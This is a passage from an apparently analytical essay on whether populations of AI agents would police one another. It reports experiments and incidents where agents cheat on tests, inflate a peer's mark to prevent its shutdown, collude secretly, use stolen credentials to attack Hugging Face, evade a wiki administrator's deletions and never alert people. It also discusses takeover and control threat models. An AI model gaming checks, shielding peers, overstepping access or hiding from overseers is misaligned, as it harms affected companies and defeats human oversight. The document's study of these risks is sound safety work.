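Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents would report a teammate that admitted cheating. Each of their 420 teams had three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. The agents each had a programming task with one faulty test, so they could pass every test only by cheating. The fourth member either said nothing, said it had reported the fault honestly, or said it had cheated and that everyone did. The table gives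 the share of agents that cheated in each case, and the share that told the user about the cheat:

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate | Reported the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 0–20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 0–20% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 0–20% |
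| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 0–20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0–20% |

Only the two models that never cheated usually reported the cheat. All the agents in a team except the scripted member ran the same model, so most teams had either several agents willing to report or almost none. But some agents that didn't report the cheat weren't trying to protect it. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents submitted their work as soon as it passed the tests, so they never opened the cheat's message.

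Some agents also adopted the cheat's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the scripted member said so, compared with 3.4% when it was silent. Several called cheating "the team norm". One member can therefore give a group a bad rule, which the group might then enforce. Telling agents that a human auditor read the team chat raised reporting from 29% to 31%, a difference that could be due to chance.

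*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an article in The Next Web, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents had to discover the cheating themselves, which is harder than reporting a confession. A hundred agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under orders not to cheat. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and false proofs of the other 34 followed within half an hour.

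Fourteen agents cheated, including five that had refused at first, and 62 never noticed. The remaining 24 objected by checking proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to continue. This means 63% of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating opposed it. All 100 agents ran the same model, so copies can disagree, at least when they are assigned different personalities and see different things.

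The objectors could not penalise anyone, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. One of the agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. The shared library of proofs had spread the cheating method, but it also let honest agents find the false proofs.

### Shielding a colleague

Agents are less reliable judges when a bad report would harm another agent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models. In some tests, an agent marked another agent's work, which deserved to fail, knowing that a failing mark would lead to the other agent's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked, for example by inflating its mark or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often when the two agents had worked well together,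 at rates of up to 99%.

A replication on LessWrong, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in five of the models, though some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would be fired, the four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour does not seem to be loyalty among AIs. It may be closer to the reluctance Rehm found in agents voting to exile a named member.

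These results raise a problem for reputation systems, because a record of past dealings that helps agents avoid defectors can also make them lenient towards partners they like. A designer might reduce this leniency by not telling the marker about the other agent's history or the consequences of a failing mark.

### Remedies from competition law

Competition authorities often break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents. The first to report a cartel and hand over its records would escape punishment, and agents that reported later would get less leniency.

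The chance of getting caught determines whether such an offer works. In the pricing example, an agent that expects the cartel to last another 30 days can earn 5,400 by staying silent. Suppose it would keep that money but pay a penalty of 10,000 if an auditor discovered the cartel. If the chance of discovery is above 54%, the agent does better by reporting at once. If the chance is only 30%, silence is worth 2,400 on average, so the operator would have to offer more than that.

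Large rewards for reporting could lead agents to take turns forming cartels and reporting them. Agents could also accuse innocent competitors, as some did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. And rewards would not draw a confession from an agent that has learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee to protect the first agent that cuts its price. If the others retaliate, the operator reimburses that agent for its lost revenue. An agent that undercut the cartel would then gain 420 without risking later losses. If every agent expected this, prices would fall immediately and the operator would never have to pay. But retaliation can look like ordinary competition, since both may consist of matching a rival's lower price.

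Audits make the threat of discovering collusion credible. Idowu and colleagues recommend recording agents' messages, prices and use of shared memory, then checking some records at random as well as any that look suspicious. But agents that run the same model might choose the same price without coordinating. To tell whether they coordinated, an auditor needs to know the price that competition would have produced, which may be unknown in a new kind of market.

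A market's designer can also make collusion harder in advance, for example with sealed bids, delayed information about rivals' prices, changes to agents' names or new competitors. When a fourth company entered the French mobile phone market in 2012, the three existing companies stopped jointly holding back cheap plans. Hiding prices would help in the pricing example too, because a cartel that is slow to notice a price cut has to retaliate for much longer.

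Several of these measures would also weaken honest policing, because changing agents' names erases their reputations and hiding their conduct protects free-riders. The computing pool could avoid part of this conflict by showing members how many hours each contributes but not what prices each charges. Members need to know the hours to enforce their rule, while knowing the prices would mostly help them run a cartel.

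### Who is responsible for joint conduct?

If each of the four agents has separately learned to match the lowest listed price and never go below it, the price stays high without any agreement. Removing one agent doesn't change how the other three behave. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular people and meetings, but Idowu and colleagues point out that it is much harder to trace an AI agent's behaviour to a particular part of its training.

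An operator could penalise the results of collusion, such as high prices, without proving that the agents intended to collude. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, simple learning programs lost points for charging more than the market average, and collusion almost disappeared as the penalty grew. But if every agent charges the same price, as in Anthropic's market, none is above the average and the penalty never applies. The operator would then need an independent estimate of the competitive price, as an auditor would. Penalties that are too broad could also discourage useful cooperation, such as sharing spare computing time.

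### Looking inside the agents

Agents may collude without revealing it in what they write. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated secretly. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. It uses probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in these numbers, and combines the results for all the agents in a group.

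Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents had orders to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which one player counted cards and secretly signalled to a partner through ordinary conversation. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen colluding game as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1. When Claude Sonnet 5 looked for suspicious behaviour in the text alone, it flagged every game, according to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*.

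The probes were worse at detecting collusion that nobody had ordered. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer an explanation in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* In the earlier tests, every colluder had orders to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the orders alone. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same orders and refused them. The published probe scored 0.46 at distinguishing these agents from colluders, no better than guessing. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once they removed the orders from the agents' input.

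A group that relied on such a probe might punish the members that had refused to join a conspiracy, even though they would be the best witnesses to it.

Mohsin and Rahman did find traces of the decision itself. They gave agents the same invitation to collude, let each one choose, and trained a probe on the choices. The probe scored 0.73 even without the invitation in the agents' input. At one false alarm per 100 honest groups, it caught 45% of attempts. If one group in 1,000 colluded, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct. The alarms could help an auditor decide which groups to examine, but they would be a poor basis for excluding anyone.

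Probes also need access to a model's internal workings. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for open-weight models, but competing companies are unlikely to give it to one another's agents. Probes are therefore better suited to a developer or an outside inspector than to peer agents.

### Relying on agents with different aims

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) proposes using disagreement among agents as a safeguard. The paper argues that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that an advanced AI will always act as people want, so people should maintain a variety of competing agents with only partly overlapping aims and side with whichever are closest to human interests.

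They argue that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. If each of ten agents had a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten would is one in ten billion. But this holds only if the agents fail independently. If a single fault had a 1% chance of making them all harmful, adding more agents could not reduce the risk below 1%.

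Combining models from different companies may make shared faults less likely, and Idowu and colleagues cite research by Keppo and colleagues in which more varied agents colluded less. A model that refuses to collude can also block others' plans, as in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the secret hint every time but usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's proposed alliances and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's went ahead. More would have gone ahead if they had chosen other partners, since other models would have accepted.

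Other results are less encouraging. Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams that mixed models from different companies. Agents cheated 71.7% of the time after a teammate admitted cheating, compared with 60% when the teammate was silent, and an honest teammate no longer reduced cheating. In simulated worlds run by the company Emergence AI, a mixed population recorded 352 crimes, which Euronews (2026) describes as an intermediate result. A mixed population may be safer than one made up only of the worst models, but less safe than one made up only of the best.

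Agents with different aims can also collude if they share an interest. The four sellers compete for the same customers, but all gain from a high price. An agent that buys computing time for customers would be a better watcher. It would lose money for as long as the cartel lasted, so it would have a reason to report it even without a reward.

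## What did a real population of agents do when members broke the rules?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI began communicating through a channel the company had not intended, and about 700 of them helped break into the AI company Hugging Face. Agents often recognised that this was outside their instructions. A few objected or held back, but none told a person. The agents also made rules for working with one another and often kept them.

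In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### How the group formed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a task and a single permitted method, and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

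On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks realised it could leave notes in a software store that the other agents also used. Others found the notes and replied. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents wanted to fool the software that marked their tests, and they came to believe that Hugging Face might hold clues about how that software worked. The attack spread quickly on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board in that period, and over 90% of them joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

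An agent that took part was breaking OpenAI's rules but cooperating with the group. To the other agents, a defector was a member that ignored a request to wait or broke a promise.

Any trick that worked would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, including those that had not helped find it. Free-riding is expected in a public goods game like this, but Wijk and colleagues noticed none. Agents shared what they found, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were almost out of working time or believed they would fail anyway. One agent that still had a very large allowance hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit. It agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that it already had almost no chance of success.

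### Who noticed and who held back

The evidence on how agents responded to the wrongdoing is uneven. For some responses the investigators searched nearly every record, and for others they give only examples:

| Response | Agents | Records searched |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the conduct was outside the task | Often; no rate given | 10 to 30 |
| Stayed out of the attack for ethical reasons | 1 described | Examples only |
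| Took part but held back from some actions | A few described | Examples only |
| Blocked another agent's plan for ethical reasons | 1 described | Examples only |
| Considered telling people | 3 to 6 | About 1,300 |
| Told people | 0 | About 1,300 |

Agents could usually see the problem. One noted that its user had authorised access to the test's target but not to Hugging Face. Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents in Ozer and colleagues' experiment adopted a similar excuse from a single teammate, whereas agents on the message board could see hundreds of others taking part.

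One agent that did not join had concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious. At most 53 of the 533 active agents did not join, and nobody has established why the others in that group stayed out. They may have been busy with something else.

Another agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, because of the ethical risk. It kept using access it had no right to.

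The clearest objection came after an agent obtained someone's email credentials and considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It wondered whether this would be manipulative, so it asked the board to approve or veto the plan. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed.

Here one agent, 38148C, enforced a rule that most people would want, without any threat of punishment, by vetoing an unwanted email to a researcher. But the same agent appears to have found working Hugging Face credentials, posted them for everyone to use, and helped hundreds of agents attack a company.

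### Why nobody told a person

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the records for agents that had thought about alerting people. It flagged ten cases, of which three to six were genuine. In each genuine case, the agent dropped the idea.

One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, which resembles second-order free-riding. Others thought they had nobody to report to because no user was present in their session, but they didn't look for another route. Some posted their concerns on the message board, as though it were the proper authority. One of these called for urgent containment after it saw a secret key in a log.

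The agents seem to have stayed silent because they didn't think of people as relevant, rather than because they had agreed to. They frequently planned how to get past automated security checks but very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Either explanation would be equally bad for anyone relying on them to report.

Agents elsewhere have done better. Two Claude models usually reported a cheating teammate, and most of the DeepMind agents that knew about false proofs objected to them. Several differences could explain the gap:

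- The Claude agents had a user to tell, and the DeepMind agents could file complaints. OpenAI's agents had no obvious equivalent.
- Agents on the board stood to gain from one another's misconduct. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about how their tests were marked, and a report to OpenAI would probably have ended the search.
- The models differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, seldom reported the cheat in the experiment where the Claude models usually did.

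A report might not have been enough either. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced unusual network activity to agents that were using an earlier improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI noticed the signs of the July attack on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

### The rules agents made for themselves

Hundreds of agents shared tools and files and often got in one another's way, so they developed conventions. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of a shared item, post "HOLD" to ask others to wait, or post "VETO" to block a plan. From 7 to 13 July, agents posted 3,810 messages to coordinate work, including these notices as well as plans and claims to particular jobs.

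In one team, only agent B was allowed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but wasn't sure whether breaking the single-owner rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how a teammate had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D, and left the file unchanged.

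D used precedent to decide what counted as fair warning. This practice gave the team something like Hadfield and Weingast's "common logic", which no designer had supplied.

These conventions could also take the place of OpenAI's rules. When one agent acquired credentials for a cloud computing service, it checked whether the board had posted a HOLD. It found none and concluded that it was free to see what the credentials gave access to.

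Agents also pressed one another to keep their promises. KAM1196A had agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chances, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining time, but that going ahead was the fairer choice. It decided to go ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

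The group sometimes protected its members too. After a risky experiment apparently ended one volunteer's run permanently, other agents told everyone not to repeat it, and the group became more cautious. Agents that set off false alarms apologised to the board.

These agents accepted leaders readily, unlike the Hadza, who laughed at a would-be chief. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to depose it. But it had no obvious way to punish an agent that ignored it, and its orders served a goal that most of the others shared.

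They also describe no case in which agents fined, expelled or shunned a member. Anyone who could reach the board could post on it under any name, so expulsion would have been difficult. Agents relied on requests, arguments and repairs. Similarly, the cooks and scientific teams in smaller experiments worked around a disruptive member without penalising it.

### How often the rules failed

Nobody has measured how often agents broke these rules. Wijk and colleagues judge that the conventions varied in effectiveness and that agents followed them sensibly in many cases. The 3,810 coordination messages show how often agents invoked a rule, but not how often others obeyed it.

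In one of the known failures, an agent proposed a fairly high-stakes action and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied in time, so it proceeded. It had followed the form of the rule but given the others no real chance to veto the action.

Another agent noticed that many others were violating a HOLD. It decided to keep complying with the HOLD but did nothing about the violators. A third discovered that someone had changed shared code despite its HOLD, and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. It planned to change the code back and post a veto. Both agents identified an offence, but the offenders faced no penalty and could do the same again.

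### Signatures after an impersonation

Early on 13 July, an agent admitted to the board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Until then, agents had mostly used stable names, but nothing prevented one from using another's. A different agent worried that somebody might be doing this deliberately.

Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of that day's work, announced that future orders to proceed would need a digital signature. It published a public key, a long number that lets anyone check whether a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. Others copied the idea, and nineteen agents published keys within about two and a half hours. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

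The scheme addressed the problem the agents had encountered, because once an agent had published a key, an impostor could not sign in its name. But the first agent to claim a name could attach any key to it, and one agent could hold several keys, a weakness that reputation systems designed by people share. Several agents verified signatures before acting, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without verifying it, then reported that it had acted on signed authority.

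Signatures made the orders, including those to continue the attack, more reliable but no more acceptable.

### How far the case can be generalised

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a single internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model tend to share the same faults, so their decisions can't be counted as 700 independent judgements. Their near-unanimity is less surprising than it would be among agents from many companies, and the case offers almost no evidence about how a mixed population would behave.

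Training had also prepared these agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. After the incident, it reviewed its records and found that agents had in rare cases used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. An agent with this history might treat a stranger's request as an ordinary instruction, so its willingness to help others is weak evidence that AI agents in general would form loyal groups.

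The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

Most of the records came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board. The search should have found agents that read the messages and declined to take part, but it would have missed the great majority of launched agents, which never opened the board. Those agents may have been more law-abiding, or they may just have had solvable tasks, since agents were more likely to join when their task was harder and they worked on it for longer. The records can't distinguish between these explanations.

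Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the participants ran. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them without their noticing. This matters most for rare behaviour, because any refusals or objections the searches missed would make the group look more united than it was. The finding that nobody alerted people is more secure, because a person would have received any warning that got through.

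### A second message board

In September 2026, outside researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used another improvised message board, this time on a little-used German wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, most of them from June. The agents were taking a timed test that involved looking up facts online, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they signed with 3,700 different names, though one agent may have used several.

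The researchers think these agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The resemblance makes it harder to dismiss the July incident as a fluke of one hacking test. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions.

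The wiki's human administrator did try to enforce the rules, by deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed the pattern and created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators. The researchers could read only what the agents posted, not their private reasoning, so they would have missed any agent that had doubts but didn't post them.

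Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki on 21 June. The next day the agents' posts stopped abruptly, apart from a few at the start of July. collusion.wiki attributes the drop to intervention by OpenAI.

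## Would a self-policing population of AI agents protect people?

A self-policing population of AI agents would protect people only if its members had a reason to do so. Agents that enforce rules on one another will tend to enforce rules that suit them, and those rules may not protect people. In the egalitarian human groups that inspired the idea, the men who restrained bullies likewise did not treat everyone else as equals.

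### Whom the human coalitions served

Boehm noted that equality in foraging bands held mostly among adult men. Wrangham argues that men who could safely kill the strongest member of their group could also kill anyone else in it, so their alliance gained power over everybody. Some of the rules they enforced, such as the rule against murder, helped the whole group. Others mainly helped the alliance, such as the rules that women should submit to men and that young men should obey their elders.

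In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, Wrangham calls the word "egalitarian" misleading, because egalitarianism generally applies only to married men, who tend to dominate women and bachelors. He calls the ruling group an "alpha-alliance" and thinks such alliances are universal among humans.

His evidence comes mostly from recent societies. Men dominate law and religion everywhere, from small bands to states, and rules about who eats the best food, who inherits and who may punish whom tend to favour them. Women may not have gained much when the lone alpha disappeared. A dominant male gorilla weighs about twice as much as a female, but his aggression towards females is mostly mild or moderate. In species whose females mate with several males, the females can face a lot of aggression.

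But men may not have ruled women everywhere. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* reports that women's status among hunter-gatherers ranged from near equality to severe subordination. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* suggests that gender inequality was not marked among mobile foragers and grew with farming. Still, a coalition strong enough to restrain any of its members is usually strong enough to dominate outsiders, whether or not it chooses to.

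People in other groups often had even less protection. Wrangham thinks, judging by recent foragers, that early groups lived mostly in peace with neighbours who spoke their language but had tense or hostile relations with speakers of other languages. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* describes hunter-gatherers who treated one another as equals but fought outsiders in cycles of revenge, sometimes with ritual torture.

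### Why agents might leave people out

An AI coalition's rules would protect people if people belonged to it and helped make the rules, if people could punish its members, or if members with the power to punish cared about people. Otherwise, the agents' good behaviour towards one another would do little to protect anyone else. The four agents in the computing pool might punish one another for hiding spare hours, yet all run their heaviest jobs on evenings when doing so raises their neighbours' electricity bills. The neighbours have no vote in the pool and cannot expel anyone from it.

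*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people couldn't protect themselves by playing rival AIs against one another. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, and a misaligned one has goals that people don't want. The AIs in the post cooperate, despite having no loyalty to one another, because they can bargain with one another much faster and more precisely than they can with people.

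The post compares people to a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and the nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other negotiations. The other nation learns of the plot and makes the first nation a better offer, so the two exploit the tribe together.

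Advanced AIs might also be able to hide messages in ordinary text, or predict one another's choices because they reason in similar ways. They might build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and hand it all their resources. People could not safely join that deal, because they would not know how to check whether the successor shared their values.

Even if AIs cooperated peacefully with one another, people could end up in the position of orangutans. Trade has made humans richer, but orangutans cannot trade, so they have nothing to bargain with when someone clears their forest. People, unlike orangutans, could make agreements with AIs, but much cleverer AIs could exploit people's predictable mistakes, so people might freely accept deals that harmed them.

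### The case that rivalry would help people

One commenter on the LessWrong post replied that colonial powers mostly fought one another, and that colonised peoples' choice of ally mattered: the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The post's author asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had. Rivalry among strong parties can therefore reduce the harm to weaker ones without preventing it.

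The commenter's other argument is more promising. Some AIs would probably share some of people's goals and could form a coalition around them, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. AIs that cared nothing for people might then form a rival coalition. People would have powerful allies with a motive to help them, but only if developers had at least partly succeeded in aligning several of the strongest AIs with people's goals.

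Another commenter thought ordinary software design would prevent a conspiracy. A company can run an AI so that it answers one request, forgets it, and never learns who asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make it hard for the AI to plot, but equally hard for it to police others, because it could not remember which of them had defected. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents left one another notes in a shared software store.

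In *Gaming the Future*, an online book about technologies for voluntary cooperation, Duettmann (2024) hopes that civilisation can absorb AIs as it has absorbed companies and governments. If each AI were small compared with all the others, it would need their cooperation to reach its own goals, so it would have a reason to defend a system in which nobody uses force. A takeover would require many agents with different aims to agree on a plan and keep it secret.

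A conspiracy becomes harder to keep secret as it grows, provided its members decide independently whether to reveal it. If each of 50 agents had a 5% chance of warning people, a plot would stay secret only about 8% of the time. But about 700 agents helped attack Hugging Face, and none told a person. Most of them ran the same model, so having many agents doesn't make up for a lack of variety among them.

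### Giving AIs something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to make peace with people more profitable for AIs than conflict. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes both sides towards conflict. A company owns its AI and may delete it, and has good reason to do so if 40% of the AI's goals match its own and a replacement's would match 80%. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this and might strike first. Threatening it with punishment would add little, because it already expects deletion. Their model gives each side these payoffs:

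| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would survive to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small deals, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an ordinary sale, each side ends up with 3 if the deal goes through and 1 if it doesn't, a gain of 2. By these numbers, if an attack would end all trade, lasting peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack when each side can expect more than 1,000 such deals.

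Trust still matters, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If trade raised the value of lasting peace to 6,000 for each side, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to cooperate too. If peace were worth 10,000, a 17% chance would be enough.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or give them broad privacy rights, because these could allow AIs to outgrow people or conceal their abilities.

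This proposal requires AIs to value future gains and respond to incentives, but not to care about people. People must have something to sell and be able to inflict serious losses on AIs in a war. Salib and Goldstein think people could find work even if AIs were better at every task, because AIs would save their time for the most valuable ones. This fails if both sides compete for a scarce resource such as energy, and keeping people alive uses more of it than their work is worth. The proposal also fails if AIs become so powerful that they could win a war with almost no losses.

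Peace might also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein describe a war between AIs and people that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so each should accept any settlement that offers more. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% and people only 8%. A peaceful settlement might then give people little more than 8%.

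The courts in this proposal are human institutions, and the model treats all AIs as one player, so it cannot predict whether AIs would police one another. An AI that relied on the courts to protect its property would have a reason to defend them against a rogue AI. But it could get the same protection from courts that heard only AIs' claims, just as married men could treat one another as equals without treating women as equals.

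### Reporting to people and keeping the final sanction

Salib and Goldstein think rights would make legal duties enforceable, because an AI that owns property can lose it. Those duties might include logging how it uses computing power, cooperating with monitoring and giving regulators copies of its trained model. The penalties would have to be severe compared with the immediate harm, because an AI that secretly gains power may hurt nobody at first.

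Reporting duties depend on agents either wanting to comply or fearing the penalty, and on somebody reading the reports and acting on them. Google DeepMind's agents filed complaints about cheating, but nobody read them until the run was over. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, that the DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents shared channels that people can audit and ways to dispute false results, with penalties that increase for repeated offences.

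An agent that reports to people may need protection from its peers. If one agent in the computing pool told customers that all four were fixing prices, the other three might treat it as the defector and vote to expel it. People could let agents suspend a member for a day but require a human decision to expel or delete it. The companies' staff would then have a chance to find out why the agents voted against it.

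A human veto over expulsions works only if the agents cannot get around it. The other three could still refuse to run the informer's jobs without expelling it. The staff would also have to read each request before approving it, and they would need some evidence from sources other than the accusers, enough time to examine it, and the technical means to restore an agent that the others had shut out.

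People would also need some way to act against the whole group. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch need not be perfect to discourage an attack. In their original model, if a failed attack left an AI with nothing, a switch that worked more than 40% of the time would make it better for the AI to leave people alone, as long as it expected them to do the same. But the switch would also make it safer for people to attack the AI, which could make the AI less willing to trust them. Legal limits on when people may use the switch could reduce this distrust, if the AI believed that people would obey those limits.

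### One enforcer over all the others

People could also build a single AI to police the rest. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, another LessWrong post, proposes that leading powers such as the United States and China do this together. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than people. The night watchman would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and block rival superintelligences or audit them for safety. It would keep improving itself so that it could let other AIs become stronger too.

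The proposal assumes that developers have largely learned how to give an AI the goals they intend, so it doesn't help if the reason for having AIs police one another is that no single AI can be trusted. The major powers could agree to change the watchman's duties or retire it, but they could not force it to comply. The post considers having the United States and China each build a watchman to oversee the other's side, but leaves open how the two would settle a dispute. One commenter warned that people could still gradually lose influence without any violence for the watchman to stop.

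Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to space, where a distant government might not learn of a crime for millions of years. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry an enforcer. The enforcer would remain more powerful than anything else in the colony and make sure that any new superintelligence there either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. It would enforce a short code that protected property and prohibited destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, but colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

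If every enforcer had the same design, one flaw could affect them all. Using different designs reduces that risk but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. For example, if each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of 20 designs had one. A single flawed enforcer might let a colony destroy everyone else.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcers would apply only the agreed code. It also warns that a bad code could become permanent. People could help write the code and vote to amend it, but they would have no way to stop an enforcer that ignored the vote.
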